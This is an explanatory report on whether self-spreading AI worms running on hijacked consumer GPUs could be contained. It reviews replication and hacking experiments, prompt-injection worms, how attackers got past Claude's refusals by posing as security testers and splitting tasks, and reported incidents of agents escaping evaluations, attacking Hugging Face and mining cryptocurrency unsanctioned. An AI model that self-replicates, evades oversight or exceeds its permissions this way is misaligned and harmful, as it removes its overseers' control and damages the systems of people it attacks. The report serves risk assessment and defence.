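# Could self-propagating AI agents running on hijacked consumer GPUs be contained?

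## What is a self-spreading AI agent on stolen hardware, and what would containing it mean?

A self-spreading AI agent on stolen hardware is malware that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, using a language model to work out how to break into each new one. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in computers the malware has already taken over, which could include ordinary gaming PCs. Because the attacker doesn't rent the model from an AI company, no such company can switch the agent off. Researchers at the University of Toronto built a working example in 2026 inside an isolated test network. Judging whether anyone could contain such an agent outside a laboratory requires knowledge of AI as well as much older knowledge about worms and botnets.

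### Worms and botnets

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, define a worm as software that spreads by copying itself to other computers without human involvement. It doesn't need a victim to open an attachment or an attacker to pick the next target. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the paper on the Toronto worm, describe both cases and note that a patch for the flaw the two worms exploited had been available for months before either struck.

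An ordinary worm breaks in through holes its programmers chose before releasing it, so it can't spread further once owners have closed those holes. Each patch reduces the number of susceptible machines, which are those the worm can reach and break into but has not yet infected. Patching is a weaker defence against a worm that uses an AI model to work out its attacks as it spreads, because a patched machine may have another hole that the model can find.

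A botnet is a set of infected machines that act together under someone's control. The same malware can be a worm, because of how it spreads, and also create a botnet from the machines it infects. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) gives two examples of botnets made from household electronics. Mirai and its descendants infected routers, security cameras and video recorders and used them to overwhelm online services with traffic. BADBOX 2.0 turned consumer devices into relays for other people's internet connections.

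Many botnets are controlled through a central server, which police and security companies can seize. A takedown is a legal and technical operation that deprives the operators of control. Defenders may also redirect infected machines to their own server, called a sinkhole, which cuts the machines off from their controller and counts them. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines relay commands to one another, so there is no control server to seize.

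### Models, weights and memory

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Running the model to get output is called inference. The computer puts the input through a very long series of multiplications with the weights and produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. GPUs do this quickly because they carry out many multiplications at once. They work best when the weights fit in their own memory, so the amount of memory limits how large a model a machine can usefully run.

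Language models vary widely in size. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a Google model with one billion weights on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. Stored at four bits per weight, the model was a 768 MB file. A model with 26 billion weights, stored the same way, would need 13 GB for the weights alone (26 billion times half a byte), far more than that computer has. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security expert who says copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and the article puts the load at hundreds of gigabytes.

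Small models also make more mistakes. Saxton's model was allowed to control three listed devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. An attacker would face the same trade-off between a model that fits on many machines and one that performs its task well.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it with no further contact with the developer. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests to the model through the company's online service, called a central model API. An agent is either kind of model connected to software that carries out the model's output as actions, such as running a command, and returns the results so the model can choose the next step.

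### Three things called AI worms

Journalists call the Toronto program an "AI worm" (for example, Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*). People also use the term for two other kinds of attack, and defenders would stop each of them at a different place.

One of these is text that spreads between AI applications. The best-known example is Morris II, which Cohen and colleagues demonstrated against email assistants. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes the attack as planting instructions in material that an assistant looks up while working. The assistant follows the instructions and copies them into the messages it sends, where the next assistant reads them.

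ClawWorm, from March 2026, did something similar to agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The paper, later retitled *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on a private testbed. Infection spread along chains of up to five agents, weakening mainly because the models garbled the text as they passed it on. The platform's existing sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations examined had effective controls switched on.

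*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) stresses that worms of this sort need no conventional software flaw. They work because an agent that reads hostile text may obey it, so the remedies lie largely with the people who design and configure agents. The Toronto worm, by contrast, uses a language model to drive its attacks on ordinary computers, as the security news site The Hacker News points out.

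Malware can also call a company's model over the internet and use the answers to direct its attack. Most malware that uses language models has had to work this way, according to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), because the models were too large for the malware to carry. This dependence is a disadvantage for the attacker because the malware needs credentials, which the provider can revoke, and sends traffic to well-known addresses, which defenders can watch.

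The containment problem concerns malware that runs its own AI model on victims' machines. The malware either carries the model's weights with it or downloads them after it arrives. In the Toronto design, infected machines with a suitable GPU run the model for infected machines without one. Guan and colleagues note that this leaves no single point of control that could be removed to stop the spread. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic wrote that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, though their tests did not show a small model doing this on real devices.

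Google's Chrome now downloads a language model of 2 to 4 GB to desktop computers, and *Living off the Local Model* examines how an intruder could use a model that is already on the computer. The intruder would send no requests to a provider. Google could presumably still change or withdraw Chrome's model in an update, but nobody can do that with weights that an attacker has already copied.

AI can also help people write better ordinary worms. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* examines this risk, focusing on very powerful exploits and the economic damage they might cause. Such a worm would not need to run an AI model to spread, so GPU memory and inference speed would not limit it.

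*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes worms that people release deliberately from AI agents that replicate on their own initiative. The distinction matters more to the police than to someone defending a network, since the infected machines and the traffic could look much the same in either case. A human operator can send out new versions, but can also be identified and arrested.

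### What a provider can do, and where its reach ends

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit misuse in several ways. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate programs that flag suspicious requests. It can monitor use over hours or weeks to find patterns that no single request would reveal. It can set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may make in a given time. It can also close an account, which cuts off every copy of the malware that relies on it, wherever they are.

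Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows these controls at work against a capable opponent. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Human operators ran the campaign throughout and nothing copied itself, so it was not a worm. But like malware that calls a company's model, it depended on a central model API.

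Claude's refusals failed first, because the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Monitoring worked better, because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but by then the attackers had already broken into a handful of targets. Anthropic later improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

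This description of the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which could see only what happened on Claude. Closing the group's Claude accounts could not prevent it from moving to another model. Even so, Anthropic found the campaign, interrupted it and knew whom to warn. Providers have kept up this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases of misuse from December 2025 through August 2026.

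None of these controls works on a model running on a victim's GPU. An open-weight model may come with trained refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them by retraining, and the developer can't correct that copy. The requests never leave the infected machines, so the developer has no record to search for suspicious patterns and no account to limit or close. Defenders also lose the provider's list of victims. Anthropic could warn organisations because the attack had passed through its servers, whereas a locally run agent leaves its traces scattered across the networks it has entered.

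This independence limits the attacker's speed, because the malware runs only as fast as the hardware it has captured, and a consumer GPU is much slower than a data centre. Moving weights between machines also requires large file transfers, which, as Arntz notes, could make replication easier to detect. However, the Toronto team warns on CleverHans Lab's *Latest research* page that such an attacker will have more computing power available as more consumer devices become able to run language models.

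### Four goals that are easy to confuse

"Stopping" an AI worm can mean slowing its growth, containing it, reducing the damage it does or eradicating it. A measure can achieve one of these without helping with the others.

An outbreak's doubling time is how long the number of infected machines takes to double early on. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a worm on household devices. An outbreak that starts with 100 machines and doubles every two days reaches 102,400 after 20 days, if it doesn't run short of susceptible machines. If defenders stretch the doubling time to four days, it reaches 3,200 in the same period. This gives them much more time to finish a patch, but the outbreak will still pass 100,000 about three weeks later.

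Containment means that the number of infected machines falls. This happens when each infected machine infects fewer than one other, on average, before someone cleans or disconnects it. This average is called the reproduction number. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example with invented figures for two classes of AI agents that infect each other. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.092, so 100 infections become about 240 after ten rounds of spread. Isolating the agents from outside channels and preventing the infection from persisting together lower the number to 0.381, so 100 infections shrink to about six in three rounds. The example concerns infectious text, but the same threshold of one applies to a worm on GPUs, and defenders cannot judge the danger by looking at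 one type of machine at a time.

Slowing an outbreak can be enough to contain it. The removal rate is the share of infected machines that owners and defenders clean or disconnect in a given time. If that rate holds steady while each new infection takes longer, each infected machine infects fewer others before it is cleaned or disconnected.

The damage malware does depends on more than how many machines it infects. Most people whose devices belong to a large botnet that relays traffic may not notice it, while malware that wipes one hospital's records can endanger patients. The espionage campaign harmed a handful of organisations without spreading by itself. Backups that the malware cannot reach limit the damage even if they prevent no infections. Cutting off a botnet's operators may also limit the damage, because they can no longer order an attack, although the machines remain infected. But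 an agent that works out its own next step may not need orders, so cutting off its operators may not stop it.

Eradication means removing the last infected machine. It is harder than containment because an outbreak can shrink for months and still survive on computers that nobody maintains or that were switched off during the clean-up. Cleaned machines can also be reinfected. Matsuoka describes how agents that are still infected could reinfect rebuilt ones, and how restoring a backup could bring the infection back. A patch protects a cleaned machine from the same attack by an ordinary worm, but an AI worm may return through a different hole, so to eradicate it, defenders would have to keep the reproduction number below one until the last copy is gone.

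Every measure, from patching to a court-ordered seizure, therefore has to be judged against all four goals. A patch lowers the reproduction number by reducing the number of susceptible machines, but it does not clean a machine the worm has already infected. Disconnecting an infected computer stops it from infecting others, but cannot recover data the attacker has already taken.

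## What have laboratory tests and real attacks shown so far?

Between December 2024 and June 2026, researchers went from testing whether a language model could install a copy of itself to releasing a worm that spread through a test network for a week with no human help. Nobody was defending the machines in that network. The best-known real attacks that use AI have relied on models that did not run on the victims' computers.

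### Copying without breaking in

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published the first well-known replication tests in December 2024. They connected language models to software that could run commands and had the models try to make separate, working copies of themselves. According to *Resource acquisition*, an online summary of this research, a 70-billion-weight Llama model from Meta succeeded in 50% of trials and a 72-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba succeeded in 90%. In a follow-up study, 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded. Some had only 14 billion weights and could run on a PC, according to the team's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*.

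In these tests, the researchers gave the models access to the computer that would hold the copy, so the models didn't have to hack anything. The tests measured whether a model could find its own files, move them and get them running again.

*RepliBench*, a benchmark the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the parts of replication separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting the model up on new hardware and staying there for a long time. The institute tested five leading models and found that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts at each task.

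*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rated the Fudan evidence for autonomous replication "weakly plausible" but rated the capability "weakly implausible" based on *RepliBench*. Neither project showed a model replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles, such as having to find computing power and avoid detection.

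*RepliBench* also sets a harder task than a worm's author would face. It is designed around a company's model escaping, in which case the model would have to steal its own weights and find somewhere to run. Someone building a worm can download an open-weight model and, if the worm works, use the victims' computing power. A low score on stealing weights is therefore weak evidence that such a person would fail. The early tests also left out breaking into other computers, which a worm must do.

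### Breaking in and copying

The security lab Palisade Research added the break-in in May 2026. In the experiments that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports, an agent had to enter a server through a flaw in its website, find a login there and use it to copy across a model's weights, the software for running the model and the agent's own instructions. Palisade counted a run as a success if the copied model then answered requests. Its team carried out more than 1,000 runs in all. The results on the first and most heavily tested server were:

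| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Working copies, all runs | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 127 | 0% |
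| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | its own | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | its own | 0 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | its own | 16 of 59 | 33% |

The widely reported rise from 6% to 81% was between two Claude models that Anthropic released nine months apart. Neither model copied itself, because Claude's weights can't be accessed through Anthropic's API. The agent installed Qwen's weights instead, and Anthropic could still switch off the Claude model doing the hacking.

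The rise came mostly from models getting better at carrying out long installations on unfamiliar computers, and very little of it came from better hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse and got a working model in 29. Installing software is ordinary system administration, which customers want models to do well, so developers are unlikely to hold this ability back.

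The Qwen results bear more directly on containment because these models did copy their own weights, and the copies did not depend on any company's service. The smallest model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion weights, did best. It took control of the server in 28 of the 48 runs it did not refuse and produced a working copy in 16. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. An older Qwen model with 35 billion weights never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so four times.

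Some of these success rates depend heavily on whether refusals count as failures. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those would cut its success rate from 19% to 7%. Leaving refusals out makes sense when judging the danger from a worm, since an attacker could retrain the model not to refuse. But they should count as failures when measuring how much protection a provider's refusals gave, which puts GPT-5.4's success rate at 15%.

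Palisade also tested whether a copy could attack the next machine. It started new attacks from servers on which the large Qwen model had installed itself. These succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third, where the targets had different flaws. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand times at those rates (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), so one successful chain is far from showing that the process is reliable. But a real worm could try again, and its copies could try many machines, so the low figure doesn't show that an outbreak would die out.

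Palisade did demonstrate such a chain with the 27-billion-weight model. Starting from one instruction on a machine in Canada, the agent copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. The researchers ended the experiment there, with the last copy ready to continue. They had rented all four machines, with 80 GB GPUs, and had set up each one so that the name in the agent's instructions led to the next target. The agent therefore had to work out how to break into each target, but didn't have to search the internet for targets.

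### The Toronto worm

Palisade's agent could copy itself only to a machine with a large GPU. Guan and colleagues avoided this restriction by sharing the model among infected machines, so even a camera or an office server can take part in the attack. If a GPU machine is overloaded or goes offline, the other GPU machines take over its requests.

The team built its worm on an open-weight model from 2025, which it has not named and did not retrain. Small models like this one lose track of what they have already tried and often write faulty code, so the team added a program that breaks an attack into small steps and supplies technical information the model lacks. The team argues that earlier studies underestimated small models because those models lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. The argument fits the results, but outsiders can't yet check it because the team withheld the program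 to avoid helping attackers and is still arranging access for vetted researchers.

The test network imitated a company network and had 33 virtual machines, which ran Linux or Windows or stood in for smart devices. Five represented machines with GPUs. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on a single machine, gave it no information about the rest of the network and let it run for seven days without intervening. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

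Guan and colleagues describe 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified and 70% of the network's 33 machines. Their 61.8% figure for machines that received a copy is a share of all 33.

Despite these totals, most individual attacks failed. The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained administrator access in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model identified the weakness and chose a suitable approach but then wrote faulty attack code. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a working copy of itself 88% of the time.

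The worm reached so many machines because its copies kept retrying the ones they had failed to enter. Some machines must have been much harder to enter than others, because about ten of the 33 remained uncompromised after a week of repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per machine would be enough to enter 82% of them. The 44% average also gives extra weight to the hard machines, because they added many failed attempts to the count, while the easy ones were entered quickly and then no longer counted. When the team weighted each machine equally, the success rate rose to a little over 50%.

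The team also tested the worm on three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm had access to published information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners therefore can't assume that an older model will be unable to exploit a newly published flaw. The team doesn't claim that the worm can find unknown flaws.

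In the main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs rather than on hijacked ones, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. When the worm captured one of the five "GPU machines", it launched more copies of itself but did not have to set up the model there. The team tested model setup separately on machines with real GPUs, and the worm succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

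Guan and colleagues say that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, because a worm that fails to set up a new model can fall back on one it already has. They accept that the pool may have made the worm faster than if it had started with a single GPU. Even with the pool, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Together, the two experiments make it likely that a worm could sustain itself on captured hardware, but neither shows the whole cycle, in which the worm captures GPUs, shares them among a growing number of copies and keeps spreading at the speed those GPUs allow.

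The GPUs were also large. The team used NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre card, and the RTX PRO 6000, made for professional workstations. Palisade used the A100 and the more powerful H100. It notes that its two smallest models have fewer than 40 billion weights, the limit that the research group Epoch AI gives for the best consumer cards, but it did not run them on such a card. The results therefore show what an agent could do with stolen professional hardware, but not how well the same agent would work on a gaming PC.

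On several occasions, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The team therefore could not trust the worm's records and inspected the machines directly to confirm each infection. They also placed every safety barrier outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter it.

### How realistic were the tests?

Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Page that the Toronto worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". Every test machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any program that watches for intruders. Agee thought even basic monitoring could have caught some of the worm's activity.

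The Toronto team had stated most of this in its paper. In the questions and answers on their website, Guan and colleagues go further and call the test network a worst case, because any machine in it could reach any other. They expect that even basic separation would substantially limit the worm's reach, and they list traces that the prototype consistently leaves for defenders to find. They defend the experiment by saying they wanted to measure whether a small model could work out attacks on varied machines. They also argue that outdated software and careless settings remain common in company networks, and that better models will make fewer failed attempts.

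The Toronto results are good evidence that such a worm is possible, but they don't help much in judging whether it could be contained, which depends on its reproduction number. In a network where one machine in 50 has a usable weakness, a worm would spend most of its stolen computing time on machines it can't enter, and defenders would have more failed attempts to notice. The Toronto figures can't be scaled down to such a network by simple division, because nobody measured how long it takes before the worm stops attacking a secure machine.

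In June 2026, a Fudan team that again included Pan tested part of this problem by setting 19 models against 300 servers (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). Each server ran one program with a publicly known flaw and either one or three programs without any. The agent received the server's address and some standard security-testing tools, and had to gain control of the server within 40 minutes or 40 steps. It had three tries and needed to succeed only once.

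The success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came close to 70%, and adding secure programs to the servers lowered their rates by two percentage points or less. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, got into about half the servers but is far too large for a single GPU. Qwen3-32B, which is nearer the size a worm could use, succeeded on 29.3% of the servers without the extra programs and 17.3% of those with them. Two other models did slightly better on the servers with extra programs, which Luo and colleagues attribute to chance. Qwen3-32B's drop is only one model's result, but it gives some reason to think that small models waste more effort than large ones when most of what they encounter is secure.

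These servers were easier than real ones in other respects. Each still had a flaw somewhere, nobody was watching them, and the agent did not have to copy itself or move on to another machine. A server also counted as breached if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which produces higher rates than the per-attempt figures from Toronto and Palisade, so the percentages can't be compared directly. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones. Developers have since released more capable models, and the rates for the best current ones are probably higher.

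Palisade's experiments drew similar criticism, along with an objection about file size. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the agent has to move a file of about 119 GB. The experts interviewed expected such a large transfer to be noticeable in a monitored network. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought that one of the most powerful models could not feasibly copy itself at present because of the hardware it would need. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

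Palisade replies in its paper that large model files and busy GPUs are normal in organisations that work with AI, so neither proves an attack. It adds that its agent needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The first point holds for an AI company or a university laboratory. In a dental practice or a home, a 119 GB transfer to another computer would be very unusual, but someone would have to be looking to notice it. The speed comparison is less convincing because the ten-day median covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by careful human attackers who stay quiet. A worm that scans networks and moves huge files may be noticed sooner.

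Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's study takes up 119 GB, but it did worse than the one with 27 billion weights. Compressed to four bits per weight, the smaller model would take up about 13.5 GB, though Palisade did not test how well that version would hack. In the Toronto design, most infected machines never receive the weights.

Palisade also concedes that its test targets were soft. Its servers stored logins where real websites rarely keep them, and it had chosen every target in advance. Palisade says the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. It also published a simulator in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets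 as weak as those in the tests, and that Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. The researchers say hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, but they expect today's barriers to fall as models improve.

Other specialists draw practical conclusions without settling how realistic the tests were. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, told Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) that organisations which keep patching "on human timelines" will fall behind. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, but noted that the same technology can find and repair weaknesses. Testing the same worm on a mostly secure network with active defenders would settle more of this dispute than another demonstration on vulnerable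 targets. The Toronto team plans to release its test environment, which would make such a test easier to run.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The first "AI ransomware" to make headlines, PromptLock, was a research prototype from New York University. The security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the program, and the researchers then explained that it was theirs. PromptLock used a language model to write scripts that searched and encrypted a victim's files. It was designed to reach the model, an open-weight one from OpenAI, on a server elsewhere rather than carry a copy, and it could not spread by itself.

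In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an attack in which malware called LameHug had been emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. Each infection depended on a recipient opening the attachment. The malware then used a Qwen model to generate commands that would collect information from the computer. The model ran on the online service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access to it.

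In November 2025, Google described PromptFlux, malware that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. PromptFlux also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders, which makes it the closest of the three to a worm. But Google judged that it was still under development and could not yet break into a computer or network. It also relied on Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware.

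Reports from 2026 describe AI mainly as a tool that helps human attackers do more. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* reports that hackers linked to Iran and China appear to be using AI to launch more attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. On August 19, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about hackers' use of AI. People start these operations and choose the targets, as they did in the espionage campaign that Anthropic interrupted in 2025.

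In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its own AI agents when some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, though no person had told them to. Matsuoka calls this the strongest evidence reviewed that such a threat can cross from an evaluation into real systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. When the agents lost one route for moving data or commands, they switched to another. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack.

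The incident answers part of the objection about soft targets, because Hugging Face is a working technology company and nobody had planted weaknesses in its systems. As Matsuoka points out, it was still not a worm. There were many agents because OpenAI had started many, not because they had installed themselves on Hugging Face's machines. They also ran on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could stop and which are much stronger than anything that fits on a gaming PC.

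Live Science mentions a smaller incident from a December 2025 study, in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and used computing power without permission to mine cryptocurrency. The agent is not reported to have copied itself.

None of these cases is a worm that spread by itself while running its model on victims' GPUs. The Toronto worm comes closest, and its makers say it has never run outside their isolated network. But public reports are a weaker guide to this kind of malware than to the kinds already found, because no provider would have records of it. Somebody would have to find it on an infected machine, or notice its traffic, and recognise what it was.

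## How many machines could such an agent reach and run on?

In the laboratory tests, researchers made sure the agent could reach every target and that every target had at least one weakness. On the open internet, a far smaller share of machines would be suitable for an AI worm. A suitable machine must have enough memory to run the model, accept connections from outside, and have a weakness the worm can use. The number of suitable machines is the total multiplied by the share that meets the first condition, the share of those that meets the second, and the share of those that meets the third.

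A machine is susceptible if the worm can reach it and exploit a weakness in it, even if the machine can't run the model. In the Toronto design, infected machines without a GPU use the model running on those that have one, so memory limits how much AI the worm can run more than how many machines it can infect. But some infected machines must have enough memory to run the model, or the worm has no model at all.

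### Enough memory

The best public count of home graphics cards comes from Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its PC game store. In the 2025 surveys, roughly a third of the computers had 8 GB of GPU memory, about a fifth had 12 GB, under 10% had 16 GB, and only 2–3% had 24 GB or more. These shares have probably risen since as people have bought newer cards.

Valve reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. Applying the 2025 shares gives very roughly 13 million PCs with at least 16 GB of graphics memory and about three million with at least 24 GB. The estimate is crude because users and computers don't match one to one and the survey is voluntary. It also largely misses Apple's computers, whose graphics processors share the main memory and so can often hold larger models than an ordinary gaming card.

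The table shows how much memory the weights alone take up in models of different sizes, including several from the replication tests. The largest is the size of GLM-4.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2025.

| Weights in the model | Memory at 16 bits per weight | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Gaming card that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Almost any |
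| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 8 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 16 GB, with little to spare |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | None |
| 355 billion | 710 GB | 178 GB | None |

A model needs more memory to run than its weights take up. When Saxton ran his 768 MB model, its memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. An agent needs extra memory because the software keeps intermediate results for all the text the model has read so far, and an agent reads a lot. The owner's programs take up memory too. Saxton's 4 GB computer had only about 3 GB free while it was controlling his lights, too little for another model he considered, which had four billion weights and needed an estimated 3.6 GB.

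Very few homes have GPUs like those in the Toronto and Palisade tests, which had around 80 GB of memory or more. The RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card when it came out in 2025, has 32 GB.

Capable models are getting smaller quickly. In Palisade Research's tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights did better than an older one with 122 billion. At four bits per weight, the older model is too big for any gaming card, but the newer one might just fit on about 13 million PCs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models a single top gaming card could run were only 6 to 12 months behind the leading models. That estimate is based on general benchmarks, and a small model that answers exam questions well may still fail partway through a long attack.

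A model that needs less memory can still need more computation. The larger Qwen model uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each word or part of a word it produces, while the smaller one uses all 27 billion. The smaller model therefore fits on cheaper hardware but does more than twice as much arithmetic for the same amount of text.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* concludes that containment will become much harder once self-replication reaches cheap hardware. That is probably right about the memory filter, which gets weaker with every new generation of models and cards. But the other two filters don't depend on model size, and home computers are hard for an agent to reach.

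### Getting past the router

Most home computers can't receive connections started from outside the home. A household usually has one public internet address, which belongs to its router, and the devices behind the router have private addresses that don't work from outside. When someone opens a web page on a laptop, the router records which device sent the request and passes the reply back to it. If a connection arrives that doesn't match any recorded request, the router drops it. Engineers introduced this system, called network address translation, because the internet was running short of addresses, but it also keeps out worms that scan for machines to infect.

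The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every device a public one, which removes this accidental protection. Home routers generally replace it with a firewall that blocks unsolicited connections. Many computers also have their own firewall, and Microsoft has turned on the one in Windows by default since 2004.

This protection has gaps. Some people open a path through the router so they can host a game or use their computer from elsewhere, and some programs make the router open one automatically. The router itself is exposed to the internet, and descendants of the Mirai botnet infected many routers directly. Malware on one device in the home can try to contact the others without passing through the router's outer barrier, although their own firewalls may stop it. Routers also let in whatever a device requests, including a malicious download.

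These gaps make it hard to say what share of home computers a worm could reach. Researchers can scan the internet and count the devices that respond, but a scan doesn't show the devices behind a router or how much GPU memory a device has. A machine that doesn't respond may also become reachable later, if its owner connects it to another network or another device in the house gets infected.

The router would also make it harder for machines to share a model. Sharing worked in the Toronto test network, where every machine could contact every other, but a gaming PC behind a home router can't normally accept requests from outside. Video-call programs have the same problem and often solve it by passing traffic through a server that both sides can reach. If a worm depended on servers like that, defenders would again have central machines to find and shut down.

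Copying the model between homes would be slow. Since 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission has defined broadband as at least 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads. At 20 megabits per second, sending Saxton's 768 MB file takes about five minutes. The 13.5 GB version of the 27-billion-weight model takes an hour and a half, and the 119 GB model from Palisade's study takes more than 13 hours. These times assume the sender is uploading only one copy and nobody else in the house is using the connection.

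Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could download the weights again from a public model library. The sender's upload speed would then no longer matter, and the 13.5 GB file would arrive in 18 minutes at 100 megabits per second. But the worm would depend on a company that can monitor and refuse downloads, which would give defenders back some of the control they lose when a model runs on stolen hardware.

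A home PC is also switched off or asleep for much of the day. If someone uses it for four hours every evening, a worm can reach it only a sixth of the time, and copying weights directly from another home requires both computers to be on. The owner is also most likely to notice a problem while the PC is on. A 13.5 GB model leaves almost no room for a game on a 16 GB card, so the game would stutter or fail to start.

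A computer that is switched off can't spread the worm, but it can't download a patch either, and if it is infected, it can start spreading the worm again when it comes back on. Slow uploads and regular shutdowns therefore do more to slow an outbreak than to end it.

### Does a worm need a rare kind of flaw?

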